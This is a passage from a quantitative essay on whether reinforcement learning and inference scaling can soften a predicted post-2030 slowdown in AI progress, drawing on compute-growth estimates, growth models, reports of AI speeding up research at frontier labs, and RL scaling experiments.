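# Whether reinforcement learning and inference scaling soften a slowdown in AI progress after 2030

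## The predicted slowdown after 2030

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Many forecasters expect the chance of AGI arriving in any single year to be higher before about 2030 than after it. AI has improved largely through growth in training compute, the computation used to make a model. *AI in 2030*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Spending has risen steeply to support this growth, and it cannot keep rising at that rate for long.

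Two newer uses of computation might soften the slowdown. Since 2024, developers have made large gains with reinforcement learning and by letting models reason for longer before they answer. Customers pay for the longer reasoning as they use it, so spending on it might keep growing after training budgets stop growing. How much this would help is disputed.

### Training, inference and who pays

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Each success adjusts the model to make it more likely to work the same way again. Inference is running the trained model for users. The amount of inference can vary greatly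 for the same question, because a model can write a short or a long chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and keep the best.

A developer pays for pretraining and RL before it sells anything, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Inference costs money at every use. More customers therefore reduce the training cost per customer, but not the inference cost per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats this difference as central to the economics of newer models. The developer pays for RL in advance, but RL also adds to inference costs, because much of what it teaches a model is how to make good use of longer outputs.

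"Inference compute" can mean the compute a model uses on one task or the total compute used to serve all users and tasks. Only growth in compute per task directly makes a model more capable on a given task. A model allowed to reason ten times as long about a problem may solve it when it would otherwise have failed. If a company doubles its customers and they ask the same sort of questions as before, total inference compute doubles but the model doesn't get better at anything.

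Both quantities depend on the same chips. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run many copies of it at once. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the number in the millions. With a fixed stock of chips, using ten times as much inference per task means running a tenth as many tasks.

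### The case for a slowdown

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gave the prediction its best-known wording in June: AGI comes "this decade or bust". He immediately withdrew the "bust" and said he meant a lower probability per year. Frontier developers have more than quadrupled their training compute each year. Patel argues that this growth cannot continue after 2030 because of limits on chip production, electricity and the share of national income available for training. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers will already have made the easier discoveries. So, in his words, "the yearly probability of AGI craters". If AGI does not come early, Patel thinks the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

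The yearly chance of AGI here is the probability that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, which statisticians call a hazard rate. This rate can fall sharply while the chance that AGI eventually arrives stays high, because small yearly chances add up over decades.

Benjamin Todd, who writes on AI and careers, made a similar case in 2025 but described two main outcomes. He expected money, power and chip production to become obstacles between about 2028 and 2032. He also expected a shortage of people, since a steady pace of algorithmic discovery has so far needed an exponentially growing research workforce, as well as growing compute for experiments. If AI can contribute meaningfully to AI research before these limits bind, he argued, progress will continue or accelerate. If not, it will slow. This is a lower bar than AGI as defined above. He put the odds at roughly even,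 though he said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He also allowed for mixed cases in which growth tails off gradually.

### Nesov's arithmetic

Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about compute trends, quantified the slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) by comparing the largest training systems of successive years.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost to build |
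|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | no estimate |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, for OpenAI at Abilene | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (extrapolated) | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026 the speed of these systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. (Patel's and Epoch AI's figures are somewhat higher, partly because they count the total computation in a training run, which also grows when runs last longer.) The growth comes from higher spending, which rises by a factor of about 2.35 a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems, and from computation per dollar, which rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If spending kept growing at that rate, a single system would cost $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks nobody would pay that unless AI had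 become far more useful by then.

Once budgets stop rising, training compute grows only as chips improve, and its growth drops from 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times (from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to 0.15). Six years at the faster rate, from 2022 to 2028, multiply training compute by 3.55⁶, or about 2,000. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take a little over 22 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4), until about 2050.

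When readers of the essay checked these figures, the predicted slowdown held up but was slightly milder. One reader estimated from the supply side that chip production might grow 1.3 times a year and chip efficiency 1.2 times, or about 1.55 times together. Nesov got almost the same number by assuming that the largest companies would grow richer and could raise their budgets by about a tenth each year. At 1.55 times a year, the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045, and compute still grows only about a third as fast as it does now. Nesov calculated that even if competition wiped out chipmakers' profit margins, this would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader thought Nesov was too optimistic, because chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so flat sales could also slow the improvement of chips.

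The predicted date should also be later, because progress lags behind compute while developers learn how to use a much larger system. One reply to Nesov suggested that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

A year later, researchers at Epoch AI came to a similar view from newer data. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You and colleagues observe that the leading developers have been growing faster than the AI industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

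Once that share stops growing, a fourfold yearly increase would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. However, it does not expect progress to stop. With a flat budget, the industry can still buy new chips each year, and developers can keep training new models with the compute they have.

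### The limit on text

Pretraining also needs text, and the supply of text does not grow with spending. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that web data grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially.

Nesov calculated when the shortage of text would begin to limit training. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only a small part of their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token. This design saves computation but needs more text. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model needs about 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 to 40 for older designs. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A model trained on D tokens would have D ÷ 240 active parameters, so the number of operations is C = 6 × (D ÷ 240) × D, which gives D = √(40C). The amount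 of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute.

For a 2026 model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the formula gives 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including all the low-quality text. Developers of two large models released in 2025 disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text in training, and experiments on smaller datasets suggest that about five passes are nearly as good as fresh text and that up to 15 still help somewhat. Repetition might provide just enough for 2026. A model trained on the $140 billion system of 2028 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times. Nesov concludes that a second 2,000-fold increase in compute would do less for pretraining than the one now under way, even if somebody paid for it.

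Epoch AI is less worried. It agrees that high-quality human text is becoming scarce, but expects developers to get around the shortage up to 2030 with images, video and synthetic data. In RL, a model produces its own training data by attempting checkable tasks, so developers can use compute to get more data. The shortage of text therefore limits pretraining, but it is much less clear that it limits RL.

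### Inference as a way round the limit

Nesov predicted decades of slow progress only if RL fails to produce broad new abilities as developers scale it up and AI does not become a transformative commercial success. He did not particularly expect both conditions to hold. People who doubt the slowdown start from the same two conditions.

They counter that inference spending grows with usage and revenue, so it could keep growing after pretraining budgets stop. Investors fund pretraining runs in the hope of future sales and can decline to fund larger ones, whereas customers pay for inference as they use it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described the business in these terms in January 2026, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She wrote that usage-based prices let costs scale with the work customers get done, and that better models bring more adoption,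 which brings in revenue to pay for the next round of compute. She repeated the last point later in the year, in *The work now within reach*. Friar has an interest in persuading investors that the cycle will continue, but the mechanism is plausible.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord replied that OpenAI's revenue probably determines how much compute it can afford, but that more compute would not reliably bring in proportionally more revenue. The first point is compatible with the counter-proposal, which only needs revenue to pay for compute. The second is a more serious objection, because a cycle in which each round of compute earns less than the last will gradually stop. Ord expects growing compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, though he allows that a new way of using compute may be found.

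Higher revenue does not by itself make models more capable, because more usage increases total inference compute without improving the models. For the yearly chance of AGI to stay higher, some of the money has to go into more inference per task, RL, research experiments or new training runs. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, said he was confused by people who expect AGI soon and also put their hopes in RL on checkable tasks, because a system close to learning as humans do would make that kind of training obsolete.

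RL and inference scaling could soften the predicted slowdown, so that the yearly chance of AGI falls less than predicted and stays higher. They could also delay it, so that the same fall comes some years later, or leave its timing and size about the same. As a made-up example, suppose the yearly chance is 10% through the end of 2030 and would then drop to 3% without RL and inference scaling.

| Outcome | Yearly chance from 2031 | Chance of AGI in 2031–2040 | Chance of AGI in 2031–2050 |
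|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3% | 26% | 46% |
| Delayed by three years | 10% until 2033, then 3% | 41% | 57% |
| Softened | 6% | 46% | 71% |

A delay and a softening look much alike over ten years but clearly diverge over twenty. A one-off gain should produce a delay, because developers use up some reserve and growth then returns to its earlier rate. Moving chips from other work into training is one such gain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this shift could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after a developer's total stock of compute has begun to grow more slowly. A softening requires a source of improvement that continues year after year once pretraining budgets have levelled off.

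## Growth models: what slower compute growth does to progress

The more AI progress relies on growth in compute, the more the yearly chance of AGI would fall if that growth slowed. Some progress comes from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. The yearly chance would fall by about two fifths if algorithms kept improving at their present rate, and by almost three quarters if their improvement slowed along with compute growth.

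### From compute growth to a yearly chance

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient and the training run stays the same size, effective compute triples. Suppose that AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and that each further order of magnitude (factor of ten) has the same chance of being enough if the earlier ones were not. The yearly chance of AGI is then roughly proportional to the orders of magnitude gained per year:

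yearly chance ≈ k × (log₁₀ of yearly compute growth + log₁₀ of yearly algorithmic gain)

Here k is the chance that one more order of magnitude of effective compute is enough. I assume that the yearly chance is 10% today, compute grows at Nesov's rates, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year at present, so k is about 9.7%.

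| Case | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.55× | 3× | 1.03 | 10% |
| After, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4× | 1.34× | 0.27 | 2.7% |
| After, algorithms keep their pace | 1.4× | 3× | 0.62 | 6.1% |

A 2.7% yearly chance of AGI adds up to 24% over ten years, and a 6.1% yearly chance adds up to 47%. In the milder slowdown, where compute grows 1.55 times a year, the yearly chances are 3.5% and 6.5%. The behaviour of algorithms therefore matters much more than the exact growth rate of compute.

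The formula is crude. AGI may need an idea that has little to do with compute, in which case a compute slowdown would matter less. The even spread is also only one possible assumption. If the requirement lay somewhere within a fixed range of about ten orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude that passed without AGI would raise the chance for the rest. The yearly chance would still fall by the same proportion when compute growth slowed, but it would then gradually rise. For example, after three orders of magnitude without AGI, the yearly chance at the slower pace would be 3.7% instead of 2.7%.

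### Time horizon and research compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a growth model in which algorithmic progress does slow in proportion to compute growth. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

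The growth model has two equations. In the first, time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress, and follows a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If E stayed constant, the growth rate of A would keep shrinking, because each 1% improvement would take more experiments than the last. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

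Slower compute growth therefore reduces progress twice, through smaller increases in training runs and through slower discovery of algorithms. If training and experiments keep their shares of total research compute, the equations combine into:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025 both time horizon and research compute grew at steady rates, which in this model is only possible if γ was constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

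To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues studied two openly available model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods at several sizes, so the differences between models come mainly from compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured some of the Llama ones directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. They fitted a common slope to the logarithms of time horizon and training compute.

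The common slope explained most of the variation, with an R² of 0.906 (a perfect fit would give 1). The larger models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Llama's developer trained every size on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the largest. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

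This is reasonable evidence for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, neither of which had the large-scale RL of later models. The test does not cover the second equation, which produces about half of the predicted slowdown. In that equation, only compute limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference.

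Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under these plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Under Nesov's steeper slowdown, the growth rate falls to about 27% of its old value, so each remaining year of progress at the old rate takes almost four years. A milestone that was one year away at the old rate is delayed by less than three years, and one that was three years away by more than eight.

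The delays get even longer if each increase in compute helps less than the last, and the slight levelling-off in the test could be a sign of this. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

### Moving compute into reinforcement learning

C in the growth model is total training compute, whether a developer spends it on pretraining or on RL. To see what a shift between them does, suppose that time horizon is proportional to P^a × R^b, where P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute, and a and b are the returns on each. If a developer has a training budget B and spends a share s of it on RL, then:

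log Y = (a + b) × log B + a × log(1 − s) + b × log s + a constant

Shifting a fixed research budget from pretraining to RL produces a one-off gain, because the RL share s affects only the level of capability. Raising s from 1% to 50% multiplies RL compute by 50 and only halves pretraining compute, so time horizon grows unusually fast during the shift. Once half the budget goes to RL, further shifting can at most double RL compute, and growth again depends on how fast B grows.

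RL could give lasting growth if its returns differ from those of pretraining. Suppose the shortage of text lowers a, while b holds up because models produce their own training data in RL. Developers who moved their budgets into RL would then get more from each increase in B than if they had stayed with pretraining. But B would still grow slowly, and to offset a fall in its growth from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year, the combined returns would have to be almost four times as high as before.

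Recent data show that returns can change. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the steady growth that Whitfill and colleagues started from no longer holds. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. Reasoning models, which rely heavily on RL, seem to be the cause.

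RL's share of compute was rising throughout the acceleration, so the acceleration could reflect either a lasting improvement in returns or a one-off gain spread over several years. *METR Time Horizons* favours the second explanation and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when RL takes up a sizeable part of compute spending.

### Inference as research labour

Whitfill and colleagues counted compute for training and experiments, but not the inference that serves customers. Inference can still contribute directly to progress if AI models do some of the research.

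An appendix to the paper relaxes the main assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on E alone. It replaces E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labour and α is its relative importance. Earlier estimates for OpenAI put α at about 0.67 and λ/β at about 0.95, and OpenAI's staff has been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. With these numbers, halving compute growth slows time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

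AI labour need not grow so slowly. Its amount depends on how much inference compute a developer devotes to research and how much work it gets from each unit. Suppose AI does nearly all the research, and that an algorithmic improvement that doubles effective compute also doubles the research work done per unit of inference. The appendix's formula then gives these growth rates:

| Case | Research labour per year | Effective compute per year |
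|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown, human staff | 1.6× | 7.1× |
| After, human staff growing as before | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| After, AI labour, with research inference growing 1.4× a year | 3.4× | 3.4× |
| After, labour growth needed to keep the old pace | 11× | 7.1× |

In the third case, AI labour recovers about two fifths of the lost growth, measured in orders of magnitude, even though every kind of compute grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year. The gain lasts because better algorithms produce more AI labour, which improves algorithms further. With these estimates, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Ten times the labour eventually makes algorithms about 4.3 times as efficient, so each round adds less than the one before. The feedback could become self-sustaining if algorithmic gains increased AI labour much more than proportionally.

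A single jump in research labour would do far less, only delaying the slowdown. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and the gain stopped there, algorithms would eventually improve 4.3-fold as a result, equal to about two years of progress at the post-slowdown pace with human staff.

Revenue from customers could increase the contribution. If it paid for research inference to grow by about 2.1 times a year, while training and experimental compute grew by only 1.4 times, the formula would keep effective compute growing at its old pace. This is the most favourable case for inference as a lasting source of growth. After ten years, research inference would have grown about 70 times as much as experimental compute, so the result depends on the formula remaining accurate when a vast number of AI researchers share relatively few chips for their experiments.

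### How much AI speeds up research now

The leading laboratories have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, let them produce four times as much as they would without AI.

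Anthropic thinks both multiples overstate the gain. More code is not the same as more research, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code would still imply that researchers' effective output had more than doubled, if the code was as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

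OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were running more experiments, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as measures like this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but still failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The researchers who used agents most incurred agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days, so inference has become a major research expense for at least a few people.

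The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

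The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that measured improvement had become 1.9 times as fast, though anything between 1.5 and 2.8 times lies within the 95% confidence interval. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. The all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other developers' models are more closely tuned to benchmarks.

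METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

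If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Researchers influence algorithms, which account for about two thirds of AI progress, but not the growth of training runs, which accounts for the rest. They also need compute to test their ideas. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, if researchers do everything X times as fast with the same experimental compute, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of X^0.55.

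By this formula, researchers who work four times as fast make overall progress 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires them to work 5.3 times as fast. The exponent is uncertain. If it were 0.7, doubling the pace would require researchers to work only 3.7 times as fast, and if it were 0.3, about 21 times. In April 2026, Redwood Research's best guess was that AI made Anthropic's researchers only 1.55 times as fast, which implies that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast as without AI. METR's finding six months later differed greatly from that estimate.

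Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated a speed-up of about ten times. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her figure is higher partly because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so researchers must keep becoming more productive just to hold the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, AGI would arrive well before the compute slowdown.

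### Experiments as the bottleneck

The main reply is that AI labour will be limited by how many experiments it can run. Wiblin argued in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that if Anthropic automated its whole staff, it would still need chips to run experiments and train models, and the chip shortage would get worse as labour became abundant. Anthropic's research team had already grown from tens of people to thousands without radically faster progress. Machine learning researchers can now do some things in an afternoon that took a year a decade ago, but Wiblin thinks such gains have only kept progress roughly constant.

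He also doubted that Mythos Preview had started a faster trend. It was much larger than its predecessors, which might explain its sudden jump in capability, and progress seemed to return to the old rate over the next two months. METR's assessment covers a longer period and points to a real acceleration. That weakens his doubt but not his argument about chips, which does not depend on it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's attribution. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this is included. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can use more compute for experiments even if its largest training runs grow no faster than before. In Redwood Research's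 formula, if experimental compute rises in step with researchers' speed, they need to work only 2.5 times as fast, instead of 5.3 times, to double overall progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more favourable conclusion. He accepts that more labour has already roughly doubled the pace, and thinks this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, which imply that AI labour could hardly have helped at all. He does not rule out a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which he had always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also prove useful only in larger training runs, and developers would find fewer of them once those runs grew more slowly.

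METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but a slowdown might last decades, and over that year the supply of chips will still be growing quickly. According to Wiblin, the world's AI compute is roughly tripling each year. The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to defend a model in which labour contributes nothing to algorithmic progress, but it gives much less support to the idea that AI labour could make up for slow growth in experimental compute year after year.

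### Why progress would lag behind compute

If compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would slow only after a delay. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies would still have many experiments to run on their large stock of chips. They would also learn to make better use of their existing staff and compute, something they tend to neglect while both are growing rapidly.

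Whitfill and colleagues ignored this transition in their forecasts because their equations adjust within months when compute grows as fast as it does now. The adjustment takes longer when compute grows slowly. It also depends on β, and they estimate only the ratio λ/β. If β is 1, the second equation implies that a fall in compute growth from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year halves the rate of algorithmic progress after about 1.4 years. If β is 0.5, the halving takes about 2.8 years.

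Combined with the earlier formula for the yearly chance of AGI, and with λ/β at 0.95, this gives a gradual decline:

| Time after compute growth slows | Yearly chance if β = 1 | Yearly chance if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 10% | 10% |
| Just after | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 2 years | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 5 years | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Long run | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The chance first drops to about 6% because training runs grow more slowly while algorithms still improve at nearly the old rate. It then falls towards 2.7% as the slower growth of experiments takes effect. In practice, even the first drop would come later, because developers need time to put a new system to use.

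These delays make a lag of two or three years plausible, though neither the commenter's guess nor the value of β is based on direct measurement. If compute growth slowed in 2029, the lag alone could keep progress fast in 2030, so fast progress that year would be weak evidence that RL or inference scaling had softened the slowdown.

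## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning and inference compute

A new frontier model usually combines a larger pretraining run, more RL, better algorithms and longer reasoning, so we can't tell from its scores how much each change contributed. Experimenters can separate the effects by keeping the pretrained model fixed and increasing only RL compute or only inference compute. Increasing either one can raise success rates a great deal, but the gains shrink as compute grows, and their size depends heavily on the pretrained model.

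### The ScaleRL curve

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) Most of their experiments started from the same pretrained 8-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program rewarded the solutions with the right final answer. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the model's success rate on 1,000 problems set aside from training. More RL compute meant more passes through the same roughly 53,000 training problems.

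The success rate rose along an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the success rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. The exponent B determines how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

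For the longest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. After 50,000 GPU-hours, the model should have made 93% of the possible gain, because 1 ÷ (1 + (10,909 ÷ 50,000)^1.70) ≈ 0.93. If we assume it solved 25% of the problems at the start, it would then solve 0.25 + 0.93 × (0.645 − 0.25), or about 62%.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain | Success rate, starting from 25% |
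|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 43.3% |
| 20,000 | 74% | 54.1% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 61.7% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 64.5% |

Going from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds about 11 percentage points. Going from 100,000 to a million adds less than one.

The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. They also fitted a power law, the kind of curve that usually describes pretraining, to the same half of the run. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, which was clearly wrong. The model levelled off at about 65%, so the levelling-off isn't just a result of success rates being unable to exceed 100%.

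The run's scale was realistic for an early reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL on older chips, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it:

| Version of the experiment | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
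|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 2,542 |
| Longer outputs | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| More attempts per training step | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71% | 4,242 |

The larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the smaller one's final performance using a sixth of the RL compute. Longer outputs slowed early progress but eventually led to a higher success rate. Longer outputs also make the finished model more expensive to use, so part of this gain from RL depends on customers paying for more inference per task.

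The training recipe also affected the ceiling. In an early version, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some widely used recipes levelled off lower or became unstable, and the recipe that looked best after a short run was not always best after a long one. The researchers combined the methods that worked into a recipe called ScaleRL. Removing its components one at a time hardly changed the ceiling and mostly affected how quickly the model approached it. This suggests that the recipe already included the easiest improvements to the ceiling.

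In the earlier formula for dividing a training budget, RL compute had a constant return, b. With a ceiling on performance, the return falls towards zero as RL compute grows. On the fitted curve, increasing RL compute about 13-fold takes the model from 10% to 90% of the possible gain. To keep improving after that, a developer needs a better pretrained model, new problems or a better recipe. A better recipe would take longer to find if compute for experiments grew more slowly.

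Model size alone may not keep raising the returns. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They fitted the share of problems that a model failed, L, to its RL compute, C:

log L = −k × log C + E, with k = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

N is the number of parameters, and k is how quickly failures fall as compute grows. A larger model has a higher k, but k cannot exceed K_max. The gain from size was flattening beyond 32 billion parameters. For a given amount of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one at first because it could take more training steps.

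The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest Llama model reached only about 50% on the test problems, while the largest Qwen model reached about 59%. Models of similar size can therefore respond differently to the same RL, depending on their pretraining.

Unlike the ScaleRL curve, this formula has no ceiling short of perfect performance. But Tan and colleagues fitted it to a phase of rapid improvement, and the failure of Khatri and colleagues' power law suggests that such a fit may not hold when extended too far.

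Tan and colleagues also tested how a shortage of problems affects RL. With the total amount of training held constant, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, while using it 100 times led to overfitting (the model learned the training problems at the expense of new ones). Pretraining seems to tolerate less repetition. A shortage of good problems should therefore still slow RL eventually, but later than a shortage of text slows pretraining.

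The results of RL training depend on how a developer divides the compute as well as on the total amount. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested different ways of dividing fixed compute budgets between generating attempts, updating the model and judging the results. In a 3-billion-parameter model with simple automatic rewards, the runs with the highest reward used about 72% of their compute on updates. When a second AI model judged the reasoning, the share was about 44%, partly because the judge used compute too. The best division also changed with the model's size and the test used. Richer feedback can therefore leave less compute for learning, and a single total for RL compute doesn't show this.

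### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

Khatri and colleagues varied RL but took the pretrained model as given. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied both stages together in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess, where small models take little compute to train and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

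The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, at four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. One formula summarises the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt. L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ operations. The function f gives the success rate at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

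A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher success rate after RL, and the relationship grew stronger as RL compute increased. At the reference amount of RL compute, the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.99. Ten times as many pretraining tokens also raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by about 1.7 percentage points.

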